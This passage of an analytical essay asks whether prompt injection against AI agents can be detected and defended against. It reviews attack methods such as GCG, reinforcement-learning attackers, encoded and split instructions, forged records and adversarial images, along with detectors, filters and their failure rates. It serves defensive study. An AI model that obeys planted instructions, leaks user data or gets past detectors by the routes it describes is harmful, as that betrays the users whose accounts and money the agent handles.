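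A third group thinks it is enough to surround the model with safeguards that make failure unlikely. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but they warn that outsiders can't properly test complicated, secret systems. This warning applies less to isolation, because a short rule such as "send no mail outside the company" can work even if everyone knows it.

### What the defender has to get right

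Rando and colleagues explain the argument about the goal with pictures of cats and guacamole. A classifier has to label guacamole as guacamole but must never give a cat that label, so the right answer depends on the input. A developer who wants to prevent jailbreaks has a simpler aim, because a model should never explain how to build explosives, whatever the input. If *B* is the set of forbidden outputs and *M*(*x*) is the model's output for the input *x*, the developer wants

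$$M(x) \notin B \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Rando and colleagues have two replies. First, it is hard to say what belongs in *B*, because people can express dangerous knowledge in many ways and an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. Second, some developers have looked inside the model for patterns of activity that precede forbidden behaviour, hoping to block it in every context. Detectors for adversarial images used similar methods until new attacks beat them, and they cite work that has already got past the language-model versions.

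For prompt injection, the simple form of the argument about the goal fails because hardly any action is wrong in every context. An assistant should email a report to Ana if the user asked for it, but not if the instruction came from text an attacker put on a web page. A developer therefore cannot put "sending an email" in *B*.

A weaker form of the argument still holds. In the condition for a robust agent, *A*(*u*, *d*) ⊆ *P*(*u*), the permitted set *P*(*u*) depends on the user's request *u*, which the attacker does not write, and not on the untrusted content *d*. If the user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, forwarding the inbox is wrong whatever the invoice contains. An image classifier has no such independent standard, because it must work out the correct label from the same pixels that the attacker has altered.

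This advantage depends on the model distinguishing *u* from *d*, and in-context learning makes that difficult. Millière gives the example of few-shot prompting, in which a user might supply a few English sentences with their French translations, and the model translates a new sentence without being told to. A planted document could presumably set a task in the same way, without containing an explicit instruction. Developers cannot simply train this ability away, because much of the model's usefulness depends on it.

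The advantage also depends on the request specifying in advance what the agent may do, and many requests do not. Someone who writes "deal with the tasks in this file" has authorised actions that only the file specifies. The permitted set is then *P*(*u*, *d*), and anyone who can edit the file can extend it. Case B, the invoice with the false account number, is a small example if the user asked the assistant to pay the attached invoice, because the thief wrote part of what the user authorised. So the argument about the goal helps the defender with requests like "email the report to Ana" but not with requests that leave the choice of actions to a document.

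The reply that harmful output can take many forms applies less to actions than to knowledge. A tool call has a name and a few arguments, so a program can check, for example, who will receive an email. But an agent can also do harm without an obvious tool call. Thacker describes an imaginary application for chatting with one's email that can leak data because it displays images automatically. An image's web address can contain private data, so fetching the image sends that data out even though the assistant has only written a reply.

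An agent's defender can also let the agent do nothing, which meets the condition for any request. An agent that always did nothing would be useless, but an agent can stop and ask when something looks doubtful. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) noticed in *Learning to Inject* that models like Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which broke their test because it expected the agent to act at once. They suggest that training models to seek confirmation before sensitive operations may be an effective defence.

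Image researchers also tried to let classifiers reject suspicious pictures, with little success. Jain and colleagues cite a theoretical result that building a strong detector should be as hard as building a robust classifier. An agent is better placed because it can ask the user, who knows what they wanted. In case A, the user would refuse to send the whole inbox to a stranger. In case B, though, the user would see the supplier's name next to an unfamiliar account number and would probably approve the payment.

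### What it costs to find an attack

Jain and colleagues report that one to five gradient computations are enough to attack an image. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method for attacking text, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), as a way to produce jailbreaks. GCG adds a string of 20 tokens to a request and improves the string step by step.

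At each step, the program uses the gradient to list the 256 most promising replacements for each of the 20 tokens, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It picks 512 of them at random, runs the model on each, and keeps the best. After 500 steps, it has queried the model 256,000 times to produce one string.

Jain and colleagues estimated in 2023 that attacks on text require five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. They proposed limiting the attacker by a computing budget instead of a cap on changes to the input, such as the ε used for images. A defence would then be useful if it greatly increased the computation an attack needs. But a budget cannot replace ε, because the texts an attacker can find with a million queries depend on the search program, while the set of permitted pixel changes is the same for every program.

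GCG also needs white-box access, which real attackers often lack. Jain and colleagues consider robustness against white-box attackers too strict a standard in many settings, and note that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID get much of their security from secret parameters. But secrecy gives uneven protection. Zou and colleagues optimised several strings on open models and tried them on commercial ones. About 87% of harmful requests succeeded with at least one of the strings on GPT-3.5, but only about 2% did on Claude 2.

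The main reply to the argument from search is that a failed search is weak evidence that no attack exists. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested this on GPT-2, a small early model. To find cases with a known attack, they started with phrases that have a predictable continuation, such as "Barack", which GPT-2 nearly always follows with "Obama". They tried up to a million short texts in front of each phrase, and kept the cases in which one of the texts produced a very unlikely continuation, such as a closing bracket. Two leading text optimisers, given the same problems, solved only 11.1% and 3.1% of them. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%.

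The same team attacked Vicuna, an open chat model, with text and with pictures. Optimised text of up to 30 tokens made it produce toxic language in at most 8% of cases. An optimised picture worked every time on Mini GPT-4, which passes pictures to an unchanged copy of Vicuna. The comparison is not exact, since the team set practically no limit on changes to the picture, but it suggests that Vicuna was never robust and that the text attacks were too weak to reveal this.

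Zou and colleagues published GCG a month later. It differs from an older program, AutoPrompt, mainly in that it considers swaps at all positions at every step, while AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance. With the same number of queries, GCG made Llama 2 produce an exact harmful sentence in 57% of cases, compared with 3% for AutoPrompt. One small change to an algorithm can therefore make an estimate of how much computation an attack needs out of date.

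Nasr and colleagues found in their contest that people can also attack without an optimiser. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes some attacks that work as "absurdly obvious", though several of its examples are jailbreaks.

Weak optimisers also hurt defenders, because adversarial training requires strong attacks. For images, even thorough adversarial training needs fewer than ten gradient steps per attack. Jain and colleagues noted that finding one strong attack string for a language model could take hours on several graphics processors, so this kind of training was impractical for text.

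### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Jain and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether anyone could build much better text optimisers, which they thought would return the security of language models "to a state more like that of computer vision". The strongest candidates now include language models trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. These attackers don't need the target's gradients, so black-box access is enough.

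Chen and colleagues explain why injections are harder to optimise than jailbreaks. A jailbreak program can gradually raise the probability that the model opens its answer with an agreeable phrase. An injection has to make the model produce a particular tool call with the right address or amount, and almost every random attempt fails outright. If all attempts score zero, the training program has no basis for favouring any of them.

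Their solution uses a second language model, which compares each new attempt with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to succeed. The attacking model therefore gets a graded score even before its first success. The attacking model is small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and gets at most 260 tries at each pair of user task and attacker goal, about a thousandth of GCG's 256,000 queries.

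On AgentDojo's banking tasks, this attacker succeeded against GPT-5 nano in 36.6% of cases. A rebuilt version of the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 13.9% with the same number of tries. Against MetaSecAlign 70B, on some of the hardest AgentDojo tasks, Chen and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 21.9% of cases, while AgentDojo's fixed attack texts succeeded in at most 3.1%.

Training mattered much less against weaker targets. Chen and colleagues removed both the training and the graded score, so a small model made guesses and kept the best one. This still succeeded in 90.5% of banking cases on GPT-4.1 nano, compared with 97.7% for the full method. On GPT-5 nano, the rate fell from 36.6% to 17.4%. Attacks on a weak target are therefore so easy to find that the computation needed to search for them offers little protection.

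In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) found another reason training can fail when successes are rare. The attacking model repeats the few texts that worked, with small variations, and stops exploring. They therefore reward variety whenever it falls too low, and give successes more weight the rarer they are.

They tested this on MetaSecAlign 8B with 13 sets of question-answering or document-processing tasks. Fixed texts succeeded 4% to 7% of the time, search programs 11% to 21%, and ordinary reinforcement learning 5%. Their method succeeded 87% of the time with a single try, although they had trained the attacker on only 100 examples from one of the sets. A language model judged whether each attack had worked, which is a weakness Rando and colleagues warn about.

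On AgentDojo, which checks results with code, the attacker did less well against a better target, GPT-5 nano. It succeeded in 24% of single tries, and at least one of ten tries worked in 38% of cases. When Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on a wider range of tasks, these figures rose to 52% and 75%. Fixed attack texts succeeded at most 2% of the time.

GCG usually starts again for each new goal, and search programs start again for each new case. A trained attacker needs many queries during training, but then only has to run a small model to write an injection for a new case. Yin and colleagues report that the trained attacker needed fewer queries in total than the search programs.

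Training has closed much of the gap between automated and human attackers, and GPT-Red has even outperformed human contestants. But text is still harder to attack than images. Most of the targets in these two university studies were small or cheap models, and the attackers still often failed against the better ones, whereas attacks on undefended image classifiers rarely fail. The argument from search has therefore lost most of its force for weak models but keeps some for strong ones.

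Defenders can use trained attackers too. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trained a separate attacker for each model it tested. Each attacker wrote eight injections for each of 108 cases held out from its training, to check whether the defence worked beyond the attacks used to train it.

A developer also has access to its model that outsiders may lack. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) used automated research to discover new attack algorithms, but Chen and colleagues point out that the method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each token, which a company can keep private.

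An attacker who cannot practise on the target model has to prepare the injection on another model and hope that it transfers. Chen and colleagues prepared injections on GPT-5 nano and tested them on other models. With one fixed goal in the banking tasks, the injections succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o mini, 7.9% on GPT-4.1 nano, and less than 3% on two Gemini models. In a second test with a mixture of tasks and goals, they succeeded 55.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 1.7% in the first test. The second test had only eight pairs of task and goal, so the difference may not reveal much about Gemini, but it does show how hard it is for an attacker to predict transfer.

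## Whether an injection must carry meaning that can be detected

The pattern that makes a classifier label a cat as guacamole looks like faint noise to a person, so people defending image classifiers had no message to look for. Optimists argue that an injection must contain one. In case A, the planted text must somehow instruct the assistant to forward the inbox. A human reader, or a second model that checks documents before the assistant gets them, should be able to detect that instruction too.

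Defenders can use an injection's meaning to detect it only if the message is in the text and a detector can pick it out without blocking a lot of harmless mail. How far both conditions hold depends on how the attacker writes.

### Random-looking strings

Some attack texts work even though they mean nothing to people. GCG, which improves a 20-token string by repeatedly swapping tokens, usually produces a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and code. This is the closest thing in text to an adversarial perturbation, but unlike the altered cat image, the jumble looks wrong to anyone who sees it.

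A program can spot it too. A language model gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. The tokens of ordinary prose get fairly high probabilities and those of a jumble very low ones, so the jumble has high perplexity. A perplexity filter lets a text of *n* tokens through if

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) < T,$$

where *T* is a threshold the defender chooses. A short jumble in a long document hardly changes the average, so a windowed filter applies the same test to each stretch of, say, ten tokens.

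In 2023 Jain and colleagues tested both versions of the filter on five open chat models, with GCG strings attached to harmful requests. These were jailbreaks, but a program would produce the same kind of string for an injection. They set the threshold just high enough to let through all the harmful requests when no string was attached. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. The windowed filter caught every string, and the plain filter missed 1% on one model and none on the others.

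They then let the attacker adapt. Instead of looking only for strings that made the model comply, GCG now had to minimise

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{ppl}},$$

where the first loss is low when the model starts to comply, the second is low when the string reads smoothly, and α sets the balance. With α at 0.1, nearly all the strings passed the plain filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. By then the strings were hardly more effective than sending the harmful request alone. Shorter strings did better. Those of ten tokens succeeded 52% of the time on average when no filter stood in the way, and passed the windowed filter in 32% of cases. Jain and colleagues called this a stark departure from the experience with images, where they would expect an optimiser to satisfy both aims quickly.

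The filters also flagged harmless requests, on average about 6% for the plain filter and about 9% for the windowed one. Jain and colleagues rounded this to one in ten, which they said was too many for any service to drop. They suggested using the filter to select prompts for further checks.

In another of their defences, ChatGPT reworded each request before it reached the model. On Vicuna, this cut the attack's success from 79% to 5%, the same as with no string. This shows more directly that the strings depend on their exact tokens, which rewording destroys. A planted instruction in plain English would presumably survive, because a good paraphrase keeps its meaning.

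The result on adaptive attackers did not hold up in later work. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, built a simpler filter from counts of how often pairs of tokens occur together in a trillion tokens of text, and set it to pass 99.9% of ordinary writing. The filter almost completely stopped the two strongest attack programs when they were not adapted to it. The researchers then modified the better of the two, a random search, to accept a change to its string only if the new string both worked better and passed the filter. Its average success rate across ten open models fell only from 89% to 82%.

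On Llama 2 7B, the same attack succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time against either the new filter or the windowed one from 2023. The 2023 filter made the search take about seven times as much computation, but Boreiko and colleagues don't regard this as real robustness and think the earlier result created a "false sense of security". Image defences have a similar history, though perplexity filters still give some protection. A stricter threshold, which rejects 5% of ordinary text, kept the attack's success rate to about 25% or less on Llama 2 7B. Filtering would block more ordinary requests if some users don't write in English. The standard version of the filter rejected 0.3% of a set of English requests, 29% of the same requests in German and 69% in Finnish.

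### Orders in plain language

In tests by Hofer and colleagues, fluent injections written by a language model worked better than those made by swapping tokens, so an attacker who wants to control an agent has little reason to use garbled text. Perplexity filters let fluent sentences through, so defenders also use detectors that respond to a text's meaning.

The most common kind of detector is a small language model trained on texts labelled as injections or as harmless. It scores each new text, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold. A second kind uses a general-purpose model as a judge. A third, called a probe, looks for a pattern associated with injections in the numbers the target model computes as it processes the text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared all three on injections planted in documents and on harmless text.

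| Detector | Injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's trained classifier | 8% | 4.2% |
| Deepset's trained classifier | 99.8% (all attack types) | 82.4% |
| Model as judge, most lenient wording | 11% | 1.4% |
| Model as judge, strictest wording | 93% | 18.9% |
| Model as judge, best usable wording | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Probe | 68.2% | 3.5% |

The two trained classifiers fail in opposite ways. The judge's results depend mostly on how the tester phrases the question. The strictest wording, which told the judge to act as a security analyst, also made it flag 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection. The probe does best, but it still misses about a third of the injections, and its developers ran the comparison.

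Developers often publish much better numbers, partly because a detector can do well on a test without recognising injections. While building a data set for *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), the researchers found that a classifier could get nearly every case right from length alone, because the injections had about 20 words and the harmless documents about 120. They fixed this by placing each injection in the middle of a document. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a detector that flagged almost every document on a subject missing from its training data, whether or not anyone had tampered with it. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes a detector with an F1 score above 0.98, a measure that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of attacks caught. It still blocked about a third of a set of harmless texts about security, which the testers had chosen to be difficult. That result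 is weak evidence of how the detector would handle ordinary mail, but a company's security staff would write such texts every day.

Tests can also be unfair to detectors. *Confidently Wrong* points out that many injections in a widely used set ask for something innocent, such as recommending a book. A detector that looks for malice is arguably right to let these through. But an agent that records a made-up blood pressure reading, as in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues, has followed an outsider's instruction even though nothing in it sounds dangerous. It therefore matters whether a detector looks for malicious requests or for any instruction at all, since ordinary documents also contain many instructions.

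*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, an agent that acts on the sentence has followed an injection. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. A detector that gets only the document, as the small classifiers usually do, therefore cannot be right in both cases, however well it understands English.

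The trained detectors do even worse against attackers who search for a way through. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes an automated attacker for agents that browse the web. Its developers collected the injections that had worked, then used them to test nine released detectors or versions of detectors, including Protect AI's. The detectors did poorly, although their makers report near-perfect scores. The attacker had adapted the injections only to the agents, so they got past the detectors without being designed to. When Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the filter, it got past all four filters they tried.

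Probes have had fewer tests of this sort. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tests whether they respond to the presence of an injection or to the model giving in to it, by scoring successful and failed attacks separately. The difference matters because a defender wants an alarm before the agent acts, but doesn't need one for an injection that the agent ignores. The attacks in that study adapted to the model, but the attacker never received the detector's scores, so the results cannot show how well a probe would work against someone trying to fool it.

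### Encoded and scattered orders

An attacker can also write an instruction in a form that the agent can decode and the detector cannot. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an attack on Manus, an agent that users can connect to their Gmail accounts. Researchers at the security company Salt Labs first sent an email with a hidden instruction in plain language. Manus began to follow it, but a safety mechanism recognised the action as dangerous, stopped it and warned the user. The researchers then tried several encodings and succeeded with an obscure way of writing JavaScript that uses only a few different characters. Manus ran the code on its server while decoding it, and warned the user only afterwards. The code was a harmless test, and the company behind Manus has since fixed the vulnerability.

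Salt Labs thought Manus had probably been trying to decode the email and display it. If so, the agent ran the code while trying to read the text, not because it had understood an order and obeyed it. A detector that decoded suspicious text in the same way would also have run the code.

The attack in SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) uses encryption to hide its instructions. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at Adversa, put the encrypted instructions on a web page together with the key. When a user asked Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant, to summarise the page, Grok decrypted the instructions and followed them by sending the user's personal data to an address the attacker controlled. Guardrails usually scan the page without decrypting anything.

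These attacks do carry a meaning, but one that a large agent can recover and a small detector can miss. Writing an attack in a language the detector doesn't cover can have the same effect. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the filters of OpenAI's Atlas browser were built to catch threats only in English, and researchers at the security firm Zenity used this to get an agent to message all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. A detector as capable as the agent would address this gap, but it would roughly double the computation needed to read each document. A defender can also reject any text that needs decoding. A perplexity filter might help find such text after all, though real documents contain reference numbers, long web addresses and attachments that look just as odd.

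A detector can also miss a malicious instruction if it sees only part of it. Chang and colleagues collected an attack on the coding agent Devin that used two web pages. The first page contained instructions to start a small web server that offered Devin's files, then visit the second page. The second contained instructions to open the server to the internet and pass on the address. A detector that checks pages one at a time would have to flag one of these pages without seeing the other.

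Text that a person cannot see is a lesser problem for detectors than for people. An order in a hidden comment on a web page does not appear on the user's screen, but a program that gets the whole source of the page can read it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a set of tests for detectors on web pages, accordingly includes a measure that counts an attack as caught if the detector flags it in any of three text versions of the page. (An order carried by the pixels of a picture gives a text detector nothing to read in any version.)

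Published detection rates mostly do not cover these harder forms. Chang and colleagues sorted the attacks in nine sets of tests and found that most were visible, readable without decoding and contained in one place.

### Orders that look like part of the job

An injection can contain an order that anyone can read and still not look like an attack. Many of the injections in the study by Nasr and colleagues read like office procedure. Chang and colleagues describe a real case in which an attacker filed a problem report in a public GitHub repository. The user made the routine request that an agent look into the report, which led the agent to fetch information from the user's private repositories and publish it.

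Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, measured how much staying close to the user's task helps an attacker. In their example, a user wants a workshop announcement, and the notes give the start as 10 a.m. One injection tells the assistant to drop the announcement and print a single word. Another asks for the announcement with the start changed to 11 a.m.

They had a language model write attacks of the second kind for tasks from ten data sets and tested them on seven models, with three tries at each task. On every model, injections that asked for a subtly wrong answer succeeded more often than injections with a fixed target, by 9 to 36 percentage points. On MetaSecAlign 70B, which its developers had trained to ignore planted instructions, the success rate was 36.7% for subtly wrong answers and 3.2% for fixed targets. Injections that asked for a good answer along with something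 harmful, such as the organiser's private phone number, succeeded 18.4% of the time.

This tested the models' own resistance, not detectors, and the program that wrote the attacks had the correct answer, which an outsider might not. The result still matters for detectors, because the sentence about 11 a.m. looks like a correction, and people often put corrections in their notes. A detector could flag it only if it treated every correction as suspect or could tell that the notes' owner had not written it.

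### False statements without an order

In case B, the invoice contains no instruction to detect. It gives an account number, as invoices usually do, but the number belongs to a thief.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied a related attack that uses forged data instead of instructions. For example, an email program gives an agent each message as a record with a sender, a subject and a body. The program fills in the sender, but a stranger can write anything in the body. An attacker can end the body with text that looks like the start of a second record, with a trusted colleague as the sender. The program still treats all of this as body text, but the model may read it as another email. In tests on coding agents, a comment forged to look like it came from a project's maintainer got the agent to run the attacker's commands,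 and a forged record of a code review got it to accept malicious code.

Choi and colleagues describe the difference from an ordinary injection formally. Let *I* be the legitimate instructions, *D*<sub>T</sub> the data the agent can trust, *D*<sub>U</sub> the untrusted content and *D*<sub>A</sub> the attacker's addition to it. A planted instruction succeeds if the model behaves almost as though the addition were part of the instructions,

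$$\text{LLM}\big(I, (D_T,\, D_U \| D_A)\big) \approx \text{LLM}\big(I \| D_A,\, (D_T, D_U)\big),$$

and forged data succeeds if the model behaves almost as though the addition were part of the trusted data,

$$\text{LLM}\big(I, (D_T,\, D_U \| D_A)\big) \approx \text{LLM}\big(I,\, (D_T \| D_A,\, D_U)\big).$$

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2, 935 ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and 108 forged-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. The ordinary injections were AgentDojo's old static attacks, which GPT-5.2's developers had probably prepared it for, so part of the gap reflects the novelty of the forgeries. The detector results are harder to explain by novelty. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's trained classifier, caught 326 of the ordinary injections and none of the forgeries. A second detector, which checks whether an agent's actions fit the user's request, let 94 of the forgeries through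 and referred the other 14 to a human. For 13 of those, it gave a reason that was unrelated to the forged data and would have misled the reviewer.

Some forgeries can be recognised by form alone. When Choi and colleagues added an unpredictable code to each field name so that outsiders could not copy it, the attack success rate fell from 49.1% to 28.7%, and the agent did its ordinary work almost as well as before. This defence would not stop case B, because the thief's account number is where an account number should be. The model correctly reads it as a statement on an invoice, but the statement is false.

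Researchers disagree about whether such attacks are prompt injections. Chang and colleagues define an injection as a planted instruction, as do Gong and colleagues. Chang and colleagues include an invoice with a planted instruction to report a total of $50 instead of $500, but a thief who only prints a wrong figure gives no instruction. Gong and colleagues also assume that the attacker can only add text, so the true start of the workshop is still in the notes and the agent could have got it right. In case B, the false number may be the only one there. Choi and colleagues extend the term to forged data, but they exclude a study of invented experience hidden in résumés, because a model that accepts a résumé as true has not mistaken it for anything else.

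There are good reasons for the narrow definition. A developer can try to train a model not to confuse a document with its user, whereas a false invoice would fool an accounts clerk too. Case B also has little in common with an adversarial image, which is troubling because it does not fool a person. But the narrow definition makes the optimists' claim almost automatically true, because it excludes attacks that contain no order, even though the user loses the same money. No reader can tell from the invoice alone that the account number is false. A defender has to compare it with something outside the invoice, such as the supplier's details from earlier payments.

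### What an alarm is worth

Even when a detector can catch an attack, most of its alarms may be false, because most documents are harmless. Suppose a company's agents read 1,000,000 documents in a year, and 100 of them contain an injection. The company's detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, which is much better than any row in the table above. It catches 99 of the injections but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless documents, so only about 1 in 100 alarms is real.

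In general, if a share *p* of documents is poisoned and the detector has a catch rate *r* and a false alarm rate *f*, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$\frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

When injections are rare, *p* is tiny, and the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on the false alarm rate. For half of its alarms to be real, this company would need to flag only about one harmless document in 10,000. Few published tests are large enough to confirm such a rate. The test set in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* has 3,998 harmless documents, so a detector that good would most likely flag none of them, but a detector several times worse might also flag none. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) argues for judging detectors at low false alarm rates because one with good average scores may still block too much legitimate work.

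With the probe's figures from the table, the company would catch 68 injections and get about 35,000 false alarms. If one document in a hundred were poisoned, the 99% detector would catch 9,900 injections and raise 9,900 false alarms, a ratio a human reviewer could work with. A detector is therefore more useful on an inbox under heavy attack than on documents in general.

The company could send flagged documents to a second detector. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 98 real injections and about 100 false alarms would remain. But two detectors trained on similar examples will tend to flag the same harmless memos about security, so the gain would be smaller. Dropping every flagged document would lose the company 9,999 legitimate ones. Asking users about each flagged document would teach them to click "allow", since that would be the right choice 99 times out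 of 100.

The calculation also treats the 99% as fixed, but that rate applies only to the attacks someone tested. An attacker who finds the wording that was missed can reuse it in the next hundred documents.

### How much of the claim survives

An attacker who wants an agent to do something its user never asked for has to convey that request to the agent. Unless he uses a string that works through its exact tokens, he conveys the request through meaning, which a reader with the agent's abilities, the same documents and the user's request can in principle recover. Defenders of image classifiers had no comparable advantage, because nobody can describe what a perturbation means. The advantage is real in case A, because the planted text has to contain a request for the inbox in some form.

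The step from "carries a meaning" to "can be detected" is weaker, because the detector that extracts the meaning is another neural network, and an attacker can search for texts that it misclassifies. A detector built on meaning therefore also has to be robust in the worst case, although the attacker now needs one text that works against both models. Even when the meaning of an order is clear, whether it is legitimate depends on what the user wanted and who wrote the text. In case B, the claim doesn't help the defender, because a false account number carries the same kind of meaning as a true one.

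## What changes when agents read images

An agent that accepts images can receive an attack that contains no words, but a detector that looks for meaning needs words to examine. Many agents now accept images, such as accounts assistants that get invoices as scans and photographs. A screenshot-based web agent, the kind *SnapGuard* (2026) aims to protect, never gets a page's source text. At each step, its model receives the user's request, a history of earlier steps and a screenshot of the page, and chooses the next click. A seller who uploads a product photo therefore controls some of the pixels the model receives.

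A vision-language model, meaning a language model that also accepts pictures, turns both kinds of input into vectors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, write its output for a text prompt *p* and a picture *x* as

$$\theta(p,x)=\theta_{\text{dec}}\big(\theta^{T}_{\text{enc}}(p)\oplus\theta^{I}_{\text{enc}}(x)\big).$$

Separate encoders turn the text and the picture into lists of vectors, and the language model generates text from the joined lists. An attacker who controls the picture can therefore steer the model with the same gradient search that works on image classifiers, instead of swapping tokens. This probably explains why optimised pictures worked so much better as attacks than optimised text in the 2023 tests on Vicuna.

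A thief who sends a scanned invoice can include the order to forward the inbox as printed text, which a person could also read. He can instead alter the pixels slightly so that the model behaves as if it had received that order, while a person sees an ordinary invoice. In principle, he can also alter the pixels to make the model read a different account number, which would be case B with no false number visible on the page.

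### Orders hidden in pixels

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, imagined a personal assistant that reads private data and acts through typed commands. They attacked LLaVA, an open vision-language model, in experiments that date from 2023. With white-box access, they searched for a picture *x* that solves

$$\min_{x} \sum_{c \in C} L\big(M(x,c),\, B(c)\big),$$

where *c* is a user's request, *M*(*x*, *c*) the model's output, *B*(*c*) the output the attacker wants, and *L* the loss. Because the sum runs over many requests, the finished picture also works on requests the attacker has never seen. The team optimised on a set of 52,000 requests and tested on 1,000 others.

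One attack made the model answer every request with a fixed sentence advertising a malicious website. Another made it write an email command that would send the user's words to the attacker. This comes close to case A, but the team checked only the command's text and did not connect the model to an email program.

| What the attacker may change | Fixed sentence | Email command |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, by up to 32/255 | 100% | 96% |
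| Every pixel, by up to 8/255 | 99% | 73% |
| Every pixel, by up to 4/255 | 94% | 80% |
| Every pixel, by up to 2/255 | 0% | 0% |
| A square in a fixed place, 20% of the picture | 100% | 92% |
| A square in a fixed place, 7% of the picture | 95% | 4% |
| A square in a random place, 51% of the picture | 98% | 0% |
| 32 tokens of text, chosen by GCG | 13.5% | 0% |

The comparison is a little unfair to text attacks, because an attack counted only if the output matched exactly, and GCG usually produced the right sentence followed by some wrong tokens. On jailbreaks, where any compliant answer counts, GCG succeeded 82% of the time, about as often as the image attacks. Image attacks gave the attacker finer control over the output, which is necessary for producing a working command.

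Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried to make images that would manipulate a model's answers without the user noticing. A user asks about a photograph or a price chart and gets a sensible answer that has a slant or contains an advertisement. For each of 15 photographs, they generated 100 questions, had ChatGPT write answers with the desired slant, and optimised the pixels to make the model give such answers, with a cap of 32/255 on the changes. On three open models, the images got an advertisement into 33% to 51% of answers, while a written instruction to include it worked 1% to 36% of the time. The images therefore worked better than written instructions, at least on models that followed written instructions badly.

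### How far hidden orders transfer

An attacker who lacks access to the target has to build the picture on another model, and the evidence that this works is much weaker. Pictures that Bailey and colleagues built on LLaVA never worked on BLIP-2, another open model, and pictures built on BLIP-2 never worked on LLaVA. A picture built on two models at once succeeded 99.8% and 80.6% of the time on those two and 0% on a third. But the loss on the third model fell, so they suspected that a larger set of models might produce a picture that transfers.

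Zhang, Zhang and colleagues got better transfer between open models. Pictures optimised on MiniGPT-4 for a positive slant raised the share of positive answers on LLaVA from 13% to 47%. On GPT-4o, the one closed model they tried, the share of positive answers fell from 28% to 23%. Pictures optimised for a negative slant raised GPT-4o's share of negative answers only from 5% to 6%.

Images altered to change what a model sees transfer between models much better than images altered to give it instructions, as the 2026 attacks on six commercial systems demonstrated. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describing an altered photograph of a panda as a dog, although these are selected examples and give no success rate. Bailey and colleagues suggest that the first kind transfers better because it pushes an image's vectors towards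 those of another image, and different models seem to represent images similarly enough for this to work across them. They could not push an image's vectors close enough to those of a written instruction.

So a company that builds its agent on a closed model has some protection against hidden orders, and much less against hidden falsehoods. That protection depends on keeping the model secret, so a company that builds on an open model lacks it.

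Defenders can also try to destroy the perturbation by saving the picture again as a compressed JPEG. This cut the share of positive answers on MiniGPT-4 from 44% to 23%, close to the 18% for an unaltered picture. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues confined the changes to a visible patch instead, 52% of answers were positive even after compression.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, blank out random pixels in many copies of an image and combine the model's answers by voting. This cut the success rate of patch attacks on two open models to between 0% and 5%. They also tried a white-box attack that accounted for the blanking, and it failed. However, they ran that attack themselves, and they attribute its failure largely to its needing too much computation.

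On web pages, attackers face a different difficulty because they do not control where their picture will appear. In the table above, a square in a random place had to cover half the picture before it could even force a fixed sentence. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) treats this as the main obstacle and describes a way around it. The attack optimises one perturbation across many versions of the target page, with different neighbouring items and the attacker's item in different places, until the agent consistently selects the attacker's item and issues the matching browser command. On a shopping page, such an attack would need no injected instruction in any form, because the agent would still buy the kettle the user asked for, but from the attacker.

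### Text that people can read

*MIRAGE* (2026) notes that most earlier attacks on web agents used explicit text, pop-ups or changes to the page. Attacks that use printed text also work outside the browser. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used misleading signs against agents that land drones, drive cars and track objects, and against a real robotic vehicle.

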